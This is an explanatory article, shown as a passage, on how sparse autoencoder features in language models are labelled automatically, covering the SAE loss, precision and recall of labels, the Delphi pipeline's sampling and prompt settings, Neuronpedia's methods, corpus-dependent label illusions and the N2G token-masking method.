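# How the features of sparse autoencoders are explained automatically

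## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what an explanation of it must do

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal activity, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they mean. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large set. A large SAE has millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use other programs, usually language models, to label them. The label, or explanation, is a short description such as "days of the week".

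### Why single neurons are hard to label

A model's neurons, the individual numbers in its hidden layers, are hard to label because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. This is called polysemanticity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To label such a neuron, the writer has to list all four or use a phrase so vague that it also covers a lot of other text.

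The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) describes this as the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron values. For example, two neurons can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is nonzero for all three, so it looks polysemantic, but the two values together identify the feature as long as only one is present. If all three are present at once, the vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only for features that are rarely present.

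Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others, including features that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example. Take four equally common inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts A's next token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition. This result and their experiments persuaded them that building models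 with monosemantic neurons was a dead end and that it was better to take ordinary models apart after training.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

Let $x$ be the list of $d$ numbers that the subject model (the model under study) holds at one token, and let $n$ be the number of features, normally many times larger than $d$. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder of a standard SAE computes

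$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The two $W$s are matrices, the two $b$s are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The number $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at that token: how strongly the feature is on. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction, written $v_i$ here, and it is the vector that the feature contributes when it is on. The reconstruction is then just a weighted sum:

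$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i v_i$$

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, and it drives most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. As a side effect, the second term also shrinks the activations that remain. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the second term from the loss.

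A feature is a direction that helped the autoencoder reconstruct $x$ while keeping few features active. The loss doesn't depend on what the direction means or on what the subject model goes on to do with $x$. There is often good reason to hope that a feature also corresponds to something a person could name, but somebody has to check this for each feature.

Labels also cover only what the SAE captures. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own activity at one layer with the output of their largest SAE, which has 16 million features, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Perfect labels for all 16 million features would leave that gap unexplained. Some features need no label because they are dead, meaning they are never on. About 7 percent of that SAE's features were dead. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million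 features were live in an earlier SAE of 34 million, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

### From activations to a description

Here is an invented feature on a passage of six tokens.

| Token | You | can | 't | stop | the | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

At "stop" the feature adds $7.4\,v_i$ to the reconstruction, at "the" it adds $0.9\,v_i$, and elsewhere it adds nothing. Many labels fit this row, including "the word 'stop'", "'stop' after a negation", "bad weather" and "song lyrics". More rows narrow the choice, including rows for passages where the feature is off. For example, if the activation is zero throughout "The bus will stop at noon", the label "the word 'stop'" is wrong.

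The task is to turn a set of such tables into a description. An explainer, normally a language model, reads some passages with the activations marked and writes a phrase or a sentence. The description is good to the extent that a reader can use it alone to predict the feature's activations on text the explainer never saw.

How much an explanation must predict is partly a matter of choice. Early work asked for the strength of the activation at every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ask only that an explanation work as a binary classifier that separates passages where the feature is on from passages where it is off. They do so because features are sparse. In the SAEs they study, fewer than 60 features are on at any token, and a given feature is on in less than 0.01 percent of passages. For a feature that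 is nearly always at zero, most of the variation lies in whether it is on, so guessing its average strength when it is on and zero otherwise would capture most of what there is to predict. However, a binary test can't distinguish a feature that is faintly on for all verbs and strongly on for one of them from a feature for verbs in general.

### Precision and recall

Treating a label as a classifier gives it two separate ways to be wrong, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turned them into formulas. They read an explanation as a set $E$ of texts, namely all those that fit the description. Let $Q$ be a collection of test texts and $a(q)$ the activation on text $q$, taking the highest value if the text has several tokens. Then

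$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in E\}|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in E,\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}$$

Precision is the share of passages predicted as active that really are active. Recall is the share of active passages that the label predicts.

A test of the invented feature might use twenty passages. Four contain "can't stop" or "don't stop" and activate it, six use "stop" in some other way and don't, and the other ten don't contain the word. The label "the word 'stop'" covers ten passages, four of them active, so its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 1. If two of the four active passages contain "can't stop", the label "the phrase 'can't stop'" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Without the six passages that use "stop" in other ways, the broad label would score 1 on both measures, even though the label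 itself is no better.

Gao and colleagues recall a neuron from the first large labelling project that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" received a high score. They add that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because the features become more specific and a broad label covers more similar passages where the feature is off. An explanation can also be too narrow. For one SAE feature, they built an explanation from token patterns that had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the patterns almost never matched where the feature was off but missed 44 percent of the passages where it was on.

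Precision is even harder to interpret when a feature is rarely active. Suppose a label catches every active passage and wrongly flags only one inactive passage in a thousand. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, its precision is 0.999. On a million ordinary passages of which a hundred are active, it flags those hundred and about a thousand others, so its precision is about 0.09. The second number matters more for searching real text or raising an alarm, but published scores are usually calculated more like the first.

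Huang and colleagues applied their formulas to 300 neuron explanations written by GPT-4, chosen from those that its own scoring method had rated best. They had another model write sentences containing things the label covered, and they searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. "Years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003. Huang and colleagues decided that it did, and remarked that explanations often need further explanation.

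### What a label can be a claim about

Precision and recall measure how well a label describes the text that activates a feature. People who read labels tend to infer more from them than which text activates the feature.

A feature that activates at full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. OpenAI used this example in its summary of the 2023 neuron project. The activating text is identical in both cases, but the effect on the rest of the model differs. To find out which effect the feature has, a researcher has to change its activation and observe what happens.

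Huang and colleagues did this for neurons. They ran a model on prompts of the form "The year after Y is", copied a neuron's value from the run with one year into the run with another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match, as it should if a neuron labelled "years" carries the year. They found little or no such effect, even for neurons with highly rated labels. The year may be spread over many neurons, in which case copying the value of just one would do nothing, so this is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems. It does show that a label's match with the input is a poor guide to the neuron's effects. Paulo and colleagues describe the reverse case, a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it.

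Most automatic labels are based only on activating text, so a label of "deception" supports the statement that the feature is on in passages about deception. The most ambitious reading of the label is that the feature represents the model's concept of deception. That requires another experiment, because a model's activity can contain information that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues want a good feature to have a description of when it is on that makes sense across varied text, including text written to test the description, and an account of its effects that agrees with that description. Even then, they stay agnostic on whether models are in any deep sense composed of features.

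### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of features

The method was used on neurons before it was used on SAE features. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 then predicted activations from each explanation, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A little over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and one suspected cause was the neurons themselves.

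Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the approach to SAE features in October 2023 and showed the explainer examples from across the range of activation strengths. Templeton and colleagues applied it to a commercial model in May 2024. By then the obstacle was cost. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own open pipeline using Llama 3.1. Paulo and colleagues later quoted $200 per million features for writing the explanations. The pipeline's code, first released as sae-auto-interp, is now the Delphi library. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features with their labels and activating passages, also helped make automatic labels routine. It is still in use, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, link to a demo there of a different interpretability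 method.

Researchers now dispute whether features are the right unit. In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAEs do. In October Cammarata, who had the original idea of letting GPT-4 explain neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting the positive and negative side of each neuron separately, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis. In November Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. They examined what a neuron adds to the output,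 so neurons may still activate on many unrelated inputs, which makes input-based labels hard to write.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), one of the first replies, measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token to hold its loss nearly constant. The number rises with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, though the share of neurons falls. The same source has yet to publish its test of the 90 percent figure.

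Switching back to neurons would not solve the labelling problem. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text contains few passages that resemble the ones where the neuron fires but don't activate it, so a label as broad as "the word 'stop'" could do well on this test.

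## Choosing activating examples and having a language model explain them

Most automatic labels for SAE features come from the same procedure. A program runs the subject model over a large amount of text, records where each feature is active, and picks some of those passages for the explainer to describe. The version by Paulo and colleagues is a good one to follow step by step because they published its settings and measured the effect of changing most of them. It is also widely used. The forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* calls Delphi, the library that contains it, the current standard for labelling features.

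### Recording where each feature is on

Paulo and colleagues took 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public corpus for training language models, and split them into batches of 256 tokens. They ran a subject model, Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, over every batch and passed its internal activations through the SAE. For an SAE with 131,000 features, a table of every feature's activation at every token would have about 1.3 trillion entries. Since fewer than 60 features are active at any token, fewer than 600 million entries are nonzero, and the program only has to store those, along with their positions in the text.

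Features activated up to 4,600 times each on average, but the counts varied widely. In the 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B, about 30 percent of features activated 200 times or fewer, and 15 percent never activated. This was partly because of the corpus. On the Pile, another public corpus closer to this SAE's training data, only 1 percent of features never activated. Longer batches also reduce the share of features that never activate. A smaller SAE for the same model, with 16,000 features, had far fewer rare features on RedPajama, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

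A feature that is never on in the recorded text can't get a label this way, so the choice of corpus strongly affects how many features get labels. It had little effect on label quality, which Paulo and colleagues measured mainly with two tests. In detection, a scorer model uses the label to judge which passages the feature is on in. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the active ones. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both. The median detection score was 0.74 for labels based on RedPajama and 0.76 for labels based on the Pile.

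### Top examples or the whole range

The explainer can't process thousands of passages for every feature, so Paulo and colleagues gave it 40. Each passage was 32 tokens long, and the active tokens could appear anywhere in it. Passages this short hide patterns that depend on earlier text. The choice of the 40 passages can also change the label completely.

The simplest method is to take the passages with the strongest activations, as OpenAI did in its 2023 neuron project. These seem the most likely to show what a feature is about. But if a feature is active in 4,000 passages, the top 40 are only 1 percent of them, and a label that fits those 40 may not fit the rest. The alternative is to sample from the whole range of activation strengths. A program can pick 40 passages at random, or it can sort all the passages by strength, divide the list into ten equal parts (deciles), and take four from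 each. Because every decile contains the same number of passages, both versions give nearly the same mix, with only about four of the 40 passages coming from the strongest tenth.

Paulo and colleagues compared the methods on more than 500 features. They tested each label on 100 passages where the feature was off and 100 where it was on, ten from each decile. Labels based on examples sampled by decile had median scores of 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for random sampling and 0.73 and 0.72 for the top examples. Labels based on the top examples were better for identifying passages where the feature was off, but worse for identifying weak activations.

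Sampling from the whole range has an advantage in this test, since 90 of the 100 active passages come from below the top decile. EleutherAI made a similar point in 2024 about the first version of the pipeline, writing that scores should rise when the explainer's passages and the test passages come from the same mix. Paulo and colleagues note that a test using only the strongest activations would not show the effect. They also used a third score, in which a small embedding model measures how similar a label and a passage are in meaning. The top examples scored highest on this measure, at 0.70, compared with 0.68 for deciles and 0.66 for random sampling. The medians are therefore a weak reason to prefer either method for every feature.

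For individual features, the choice can matter far more. Paulo and colleagues give two cases from Gemma 2 9B:

| Feature | Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Top examples | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food and leftovers | Top examples | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food and leftovers | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the first feature, the top examples led to a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, such as a physical barrier, a chemical or part of a computer's memory. Given passages from the whole range, the explainer wrote that the feature covers words for separation in space or time, such as buffers, zones and cushions, and also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television show. The extra words don't fit the concept well, but they share their first four letters with "buffer". At least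 some of the feature's activations therefore seem to depend on spelling, which the label from the top examples doesn't mention.

The second feature shows how examples from the whole range of activations can lead to a poor label. The explainer wrote a label about food and events with food, often mentioning leftovers, when it was given the top examples. When given examples from the whole range, it wrote that the active tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That is true of almost any English text, so the label scored little better than guessing. The passages with weak activations probably had so little in common that the explainer described their grammar instead.

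Whether a label should cover weak activations depends on its use. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to what the feature seems to be about, especially in smaller SAEs. A label for an alarm that goes off only above a high threshold needs to fit just the strong activations, while a label for a study that counts every nonzero activation needs to cover the weak ones too. For general use, it is reasonable to write one label from each kind of sample, score both on passages from the whole range, and keep both if they disagree, since a large disagreement suggests that the strong and weak activations have different causes.

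*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes the two methods, combining up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the range, and takes the test passages from separate articles. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a small sample from across the range as typical.

When activating examples are sampled at random, a feature's score also depends partly on which ones are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the labelling and scoring with fresh random draws from the same corpus. They then calculated the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that a new draw changes nothing, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. For detection, the value was 0.18 on one subject model and 0.07 on the other. Their corpus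 had only 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, so many features had few activations to draw from. The problem may be smaller with more text, but it is easy to check by repeating the process with a second draw. The check has to compare scores, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the wording of explanations stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

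### What goes into the prompt

OpenAI's 2023 prompt listed every token on its own line next to its activation. Paulo and colleagues leave each passage as normal text. They put double angle brackets around the active tokens, with neighbouring ones inside the same pair, and list the strengths underneath. For the invented "can't stop" feature, part of the prompt would look like this:

```
Example 1: sing it with me, you can't «stop the» rain
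Strengths: ("stop", 7), ("the", 1)

Example 2: it was so silly that I can't «stop» laughing
Strengths: ("stop", 8)

Example 3: please don't «stop» on my account, I was only
Strengths: ("stop", 6)
```

Before showing the passages, Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer what the brackets and numbers mean and ask it to act as a careful researcher looking for patterns in language. They ask it to summarize what the passages have in common instead of listing the marked words. The explainer may ignore passages that don't help, and it should give one short interpretation without mentioning the brackets. The last line of the answer has to begin with a fixed tag so that a program can extract the label. The prompt also contains a few solved examples for the explainer to imitate.

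A good explanation of the mock passages is "the word 'stop' after a negation". But "the word 'stop'" also fits them all, and nothing in the prompt rules it out, because the feature is active in every passage. Delphi has an optional explainer that addresses this problem. According to the library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the explainer can combine 15 active passages with five inactive ones that the program picks for their similarity to the active ones. In this example, the inactive passages could contain other uses of "stop".

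Asking for a single short interpretation also has a drawback. If a feature has two unrelated meanings and one is rare, the instructions allow the explainer to treat the rare passages as unhelpful and leave them out. One of the solved examples may also encourage overly detailed labels. It shows three passages containing the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and its model answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The three passages support "idioms" well enough but are weak evidence for "positive sentiment".

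### The effect of the other settings

Paulo and colleagues changed the remaining settings one at a time. These are the median scores:

| Setting | Choice | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of passages | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Activation strengths | Shown | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Not shown | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Added | 0.76 | 0.73 |
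| Author of the label | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | A person | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baseline | Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Of these changes, only replacing the 70B model with the 8B one moved a median score by more than 0.03. Scores varied much more between features. With 40 passages, the middle half of features ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 on fuzzing. Giving this explainer more than about 40 passages didn't help.

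Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found similarly small effects with other measures. One of these, clarity, runs from 0 to 1 and is high if text that a language model writes to fit the label activates the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. For SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, increasing the number of passages from 5 to 50 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60. Showing numerical activations instead of only marking the most active tokens raised it from 0.57 to 0.59. Solved examples in the prompt helped more, raising clarity from 0.53 with none to 0.60 with five and 0.61 with twenty.

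The two groups got opposite results for larger SAEs. Puri and colleagues found that clarity fell from 0.57 for an SAE with 16,000 features to 0.46 for one with 65,000, and they suspect that finer features are harder to put into precise words. On Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that the detection score rose from 0.70 with 16,000 features to 0.74 with 131,000. The difference between the tests probably explains much of this. In detection, the scorer has to separate active passages from random ones, which is easier when a feature is about something narrow. In the clarity test, a model has to write new text that activates the feature, and if the feature is narrow, the model needs a label that is exactly right.

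Step-by-step reasoning did not help in either version of the pipeline. EleutherAI found in 2024 that it made explainers focus on irrelevant details and write vague labels. In the later experiments, it slowed the process considerably without improving the scores. These results are for Llama 3 and 3.1 70B, which were not trained to reason at length before answering, so they may not apply to current models.

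### Which model writes the label, and what it costs

In the table above, labels stop improving once the explainer is as good as Llama 3.1 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better overall, and neither did a person who labelled 100 features. Puri and colleagues found that clarity scores rose more steadily, from 0.39 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.54 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.61 for GPT-4o. The smallest model often failed to answer in the right format.

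Newer models do much better than GPT-4o mini when the test requires precise labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took labels from Neuronpedia, had a language model write texts that fit each label, and checked how many of the texts activated the feature. Averaged over two layers in each of three subject models, the share was 27 percent for the site's default labels by GPT-4o mini, 43 percent for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41 percent for those by GPT-5. In one layer of Gemma 2 27B, however, GPT-5's labels scored slightly below the default ones. Neuronpedia has also used several prompts over the years, so the choice of model may not account for the whole difference.

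He and colleagues trained their own explainer, a language model that writes a label from a feature's decoder direction, and rewarded it when text written from its labels activated the feature. The test closely resembles that reward, so some advantage was to be expected, but only 49 percent of the texts written from its labels in the test activated the feature.

One of their examples shows that even a strong explainer can write a label that is too broad. A feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labelled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", which fits "Hates" but also covers thousands of verbs unrelated to the feature. A sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. The trained explainer's label mentioned film titles and "Hates", and text based on that label activated the feature strongly.

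Comparisons with human-written labels are harder to interpret. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, interpretability experts wrote labels using Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and change a feature's activation. Their labels scored 58 percent, against 84 percent for Delphi and 82 percent for an agent that ran its own tests. The post treats this as weak evidence that the features limit the scores. Another possible explanation is that people write labels for other people. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that people do not always write labels with the scoring method in mind, and that labels they consider good might need a different kind of score.

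Paulo and colleagues' price of $200 per million features covers one short answer per feature. The price depends heavily on the explainer model. EleutherAI's figures from July 2024 put the cost of a million labels at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a prompt of about 960 tokens and an answer of 30. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports a cost of $0.006 per feature for an agent that gathers its own evidence using GPT-4o mini. That is 34 times the cost of a single answer, so single answers for a million features would cost about $180, in line with the earlier estimates of $200 and $160.

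Paulo and colleagues estimate that checking labels by running detection on 100 passages per feature with Llama 70B costs about $5,900 per million features, nearly thirty times as much as writing the labels. A cheap explainer saves substantial money only when someone labels a whole SAE. For a few thousand features, a better explainer costs little, since a thousand labels would cost $3.40 at EleutherAI's 2024 rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

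### What Neuronpedia uses

Many people never run a pipeline and only look up labels on Neuronpedia. For years the site's main method was a version of OpenAI's 2023 prompt. In June 2025 its founder introduced a replacement, described in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). The new method also gives the explainer the tokens that come right after the strongest activations and the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. Lin asks for very short answers too, and for one feature the word "sounds" replaced a 23-word description.

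The first addition helps explain features that predict the next token. In one of Lin's examples, the token after a feature's strongest activation was always "8". With the old prompt, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the feature "citation numbers", while the new method labelled it "say 8". These examples come from transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs.

Neuronpedia's settings page for this method, *np_max-act-logits*, lists a window of 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. It describes the method as an attempt to copy one that Anthropic used. A simpler version, *np_max-act*, leaves out the promoted tokens. Both versions use only top examples, so they risk producing labels like the first one for the buffer feature. Lin also warns that the method may do worse on subtle patterns over longer stretches of text, though no clear case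 had turned up when the post appeared.

The labels on Neuronpedia come from a mix of methods and explainer models, and the feature pages list both. For example, one page from 2026 has the label "explains", which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote using the simpler method. Neuronpedia based that page on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, or about 2.1 million tokens, roughly a fifth of what Paulo and colleagues used. In 2026, Paulo and colleagues still described labels by GPT-4o mini as the site's default.

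Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 2B with their own, which they also based on top examples. Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.43 on clarity and theirs scored 0.57. The comparison somewhat favours their labels, because they had used their own evaluation method to improve their prompt, but it suggests that many of Neuronpedia's labels could be better without changing the features.

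*Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to select training data, looked up Neuronpedia's labels for its four most important features. The features came from Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for newer Gemma models. Neuronpedia had no recorded activations for three of them, so nobody could check a label against the text, and one of the three also had no label. The fourth had a label and recorded activations, but the two didn't match well. The feature was most active on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". The paper also describes the cost of generating new labels through Neuronpedia as a barrier.

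### Labels that change with the corpus

A label can fit every passage in the corpus it was based on and still be wrong about other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before SAEs were in use. They studied neurons in BERT, an early language model, by looking at the ten sentences that gave each neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about events on a particular date, and those from a set of novels were about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list looked like good evidence for a simple concept, but the three concepts were unrelated.

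Neuron 221 was not unusual, as Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also tried random directions in the space of neuron values, which we have no particular reason to expect to be meaningful. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the lists for neurons, 82 percent of the lists for random directions, and only 14 percent of the random sets of sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit stands for one concept.

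They attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar values, so sentences on the same topic lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Within one region, the sentences furthest in a given direction tend to be close together and so share a topic. In another dataset, the sentences furthest in the same direction share a different topic. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

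Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Within a single dataset, for about a quarter of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the neuron's value rose. The relationship held in all four datasets for about 2 percent of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the relationships found in one dataset did not appear in all four.

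SAE features should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. Any neuron has ten top sentences in any dataset, even if the neuron is unrelated to the text, whereas an SAE feature can be zero on the whole dataset, leaving nothing to misinterpret. The risk remains, though. In a corpus of chemistry papers, nearly all of the buffer feature's activations might be on chemical buffers, and the explanation would then probably mention nothing else.

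Van der Ben and colleagues tested SAE labels on the Pile, on C4 (another collection of web text), on Wikipedia and on computer code. For the smaller of their two subject models, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. The consistency of these individual scores, where 1 means no change, was 0.15 for the smaller model and 0.41 for the larger one. Some of the change may be legitimate, since a feature for legal language has little to respond to in code. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both general text, yet the ten features with the best scores on one were no more likely than chance to be among the best on the other. With ten features out of roughly 250, chance predicts less than one in common, so this comparison can't show much, and the changes in individual scores are stronger evidence.

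The safest corpus is one that resembles the text on which people will use the labels. For a monitor that reads chat transcripts, that means recording activations on chat transcripts, even if the SAE comes with labels based on the Pile. A test on a second corpus can then show whether the label also fits other text. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes scores report the corpus, the explainer and its version, the method for selecting examples, the number of random draws, and at least one measure of how much the scores vary.

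## Masking tokens and building a graph of what activates a feature

An explainer that reads a list of passages has to guess which words in them matter. A program can test this by hiding a word, running the subject model again and checking whether the activation has changed. *Neuron to Graph* (N2G), by Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), automates this test and builds a graph of the token sequences that activate a unit. A short program can then use the graph to predict activations on new text without a language model. Foote and colleagues developed N2G for neurons, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to SAE features a year later.

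### From a passage to a graph

An example is the invented feature from the earlier sections, which is active on "stop" after a negation. All the activations below are made up. One of the feature's activating passages is "She would never really stop complaining".

N2G first finds the pivot, the token with the highest activation. Here it is "stop", with an activation of 8.0. N2G then drops the text after the pivot, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones in the subject model.

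The program then looks for the shortest piece of text that still activates the feature. It gives the model the pivot alone and adds tokens on the left, one at a time, until the activation on the pivot is at least half its original value. Let $x_1 \dots x_e$ be the passage up to the pivot, and let $a(x_s \dots x_e)$ be the activation on the pivot when the model reads only tokens $s$ to $e$. The program stops at the largest $s$ for which

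$$\frac{a(x_s \dots x_e)}{a(x_1 \dots x_e)} \ge 0.5$$

| Text | Activation on "stop" | Share of 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| really stop | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| never really stop | 7.2 | 0.90 |

The trimmed passage is "never really stop". The words "She would" add another 0.8 to the activation, but the program ignores them.

Next, the program measures how important each remaining context token is. It replaces the token with padding, a special token that stands for no text, and records the new activation on the pivot. If $a$ is the activation in the trimmed passage and $a_k$ is the activation with padding in place of token $k$, the importance of that token is

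$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a_k}{a}$$

Without "never", the activation falls to 0.9, so the importance of "never" is 1 − 0.9/7.2, or 0.88. Without "really", it falls only to 6.8, which gives an importance of 0.06.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give this formula in *N2G*, an earlier and shorter paper on the method. In the longer paper they print the fraction upside down, as $1 - a/a_k$. That must be a slip, because they describe a token as important if the activation is much lower without it. The printed version would give "never" a score of 1 − 7.2/0.9, or −7, which is lower than the score of a token that makes no difference. It would also divide by zero whenever padding switched the feature off.

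Padding in the middle of a sentence is unusual input for a language model, so some of the change in activation may come from the padding itself rather than from the missing word.

The trimmed passage contains only one negation. To find others, N2G hides each important context token in turn and uses DistilBERT, a small model that fills gaps using the text on both sides, to predict likely replacements. N2G then runs each new version through the subject model and keeps it if the activation on the pivot is at least half its value in the trimmed passage. In the example, this threshold is 3.6.

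| Replacement for "never" | Activation on "stop" | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| cannot | 6.6 | Yes |
| not | 5.1 | Yes |
| can | 0.7 | No |
| to | 0.4 | No |

Each surviving text becomes a path that starts at the pivot and runs backwards. Tokens whose importance is above a threshold stay as they are, and the others become wildcards, which match any single token. A threshold of 0.75 worked well in the shorter paper. The program stores all the paths in a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. At the end of each path it records the activation divided by the unit's highest activation in the training data.

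Suppose that this maximum is 10, and that a second passage, "You can't stop the rain", has produced a path with just "'t" and "stop" and an activation of 5.9. The trie then looks like this:

```
stop
 |-- 't ............... end, 0.59
 |-- (any token)
      |-- never ....... end, 0.72
      |-- cannot ...... end, 0.66
      |-- not ......... end, 0.51
```

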